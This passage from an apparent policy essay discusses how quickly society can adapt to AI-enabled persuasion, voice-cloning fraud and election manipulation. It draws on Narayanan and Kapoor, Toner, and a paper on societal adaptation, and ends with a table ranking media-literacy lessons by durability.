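These lessons take time to apply, and writers disagree about how much time there will be. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a powerful technology spreads only as fast as people and organisations can change. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners first had to rearrange their buildings and work to suit the motors. A 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, stresses the enormous downsides of extraordinary controls. Controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because bombs need enriched uranium, but AI has no equally good bottleneck.

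The lesson that new technology spreads slowly holds for political campaigns, few of which used chatbots to text voters in 2026. It holds less well for updates to existing chatbots. A factory owner had to buy a motor, but people who already used ChatGPT in March 2025 could get the more persuasive version of GPT-4o without doing anything.

The policy researcher Helen Toner is less confident that there will be enough time. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (Toner, 2025) describes the same "adaptation buffer" as AISI, the interval before malicious actors can use a new capability. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Restrictions on any given level of capability would therefore have to reach more and more people, so Toner would use the interval to build defences. Companies can lengthen it by delaying open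 releases, and forecasters by recognising dangers earlier. Toner warns that if AI advances very fast, the interval may be too short even if it is used well.

Her argument concerns harms that begin at a fixed level of capability, such as helping a novice make a dangerous virus. Voice-cloning fraud is similar, because improving a clone that already fools a parent adds little. A bank that made call-backs routine would not have to prepare again for the next model. Contests between campaigns are different because each side needs a chatbot as good as its rival's current one, so preparation is never finished.

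Small models may also catch up with larger ones quickly in persuasion. With a reward model choosing its replies, a small Llama model matched a version of GPT-4o that was less than a year old.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from AI while taking its capabilities and their spread as given. According to the paper, some adaptation happens by itself, but it usually benefits from deliberate planning and effort. British pedestrian deaths have fallen partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people became more careful. Such planned efforts raise *k* in the lag formula.

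"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into avoiding a harmful use, defending against it, and remedying the damage. To avoid some election manipulation, a country could make interference a crime and check that social media accounts belong to humans. It could defend voters with public awareness campaigns, provenance and detection tools. As a remedy, it could investigate openly and, in extreme cases, hold the election again. Detection tools need updating with every generation of AI, but a second vote works regardless of how voters were misled in the first. Romania held a new presidential election in May 2025 after its constitutional court annulled the first round in December 2024, following reports of a covert campaign on TikTok. Many voters thought that judges had overruled them.

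### The lessons in order of durability

The table starts with the lesson that depends least on the medium standing still.

| Lesson | Dependence on a stable medium | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Attention is scarce | None | People take their questions to the chatbot themselves |
| Check who is speaking | Slight | Few real files carry signatures, or the genuine speaker misleads |
| Ask what the speaker wants | Slight | The speaker hides its aim, or people tire of notices |
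| Rivals offset each other | Moderate | One side has a newer model, or people hear only one side |
| Trust a familiar name | Heavy | An update changes the product behind the name |
| Spot tricks and flaws | Almost total | The next model behaves differently |

A lesson that survives may still offer little protection. A voter who asks an assistant about a county council race is already paying attention to it and knows which company made it, so the lessons in the first two rows do not help her. The third could help if the law required companies to publish any political instructions they give their chatbots and let auditors check them. Published instructions would not reveal a slant that came from training, so outside testers would have to test for it again after every update.
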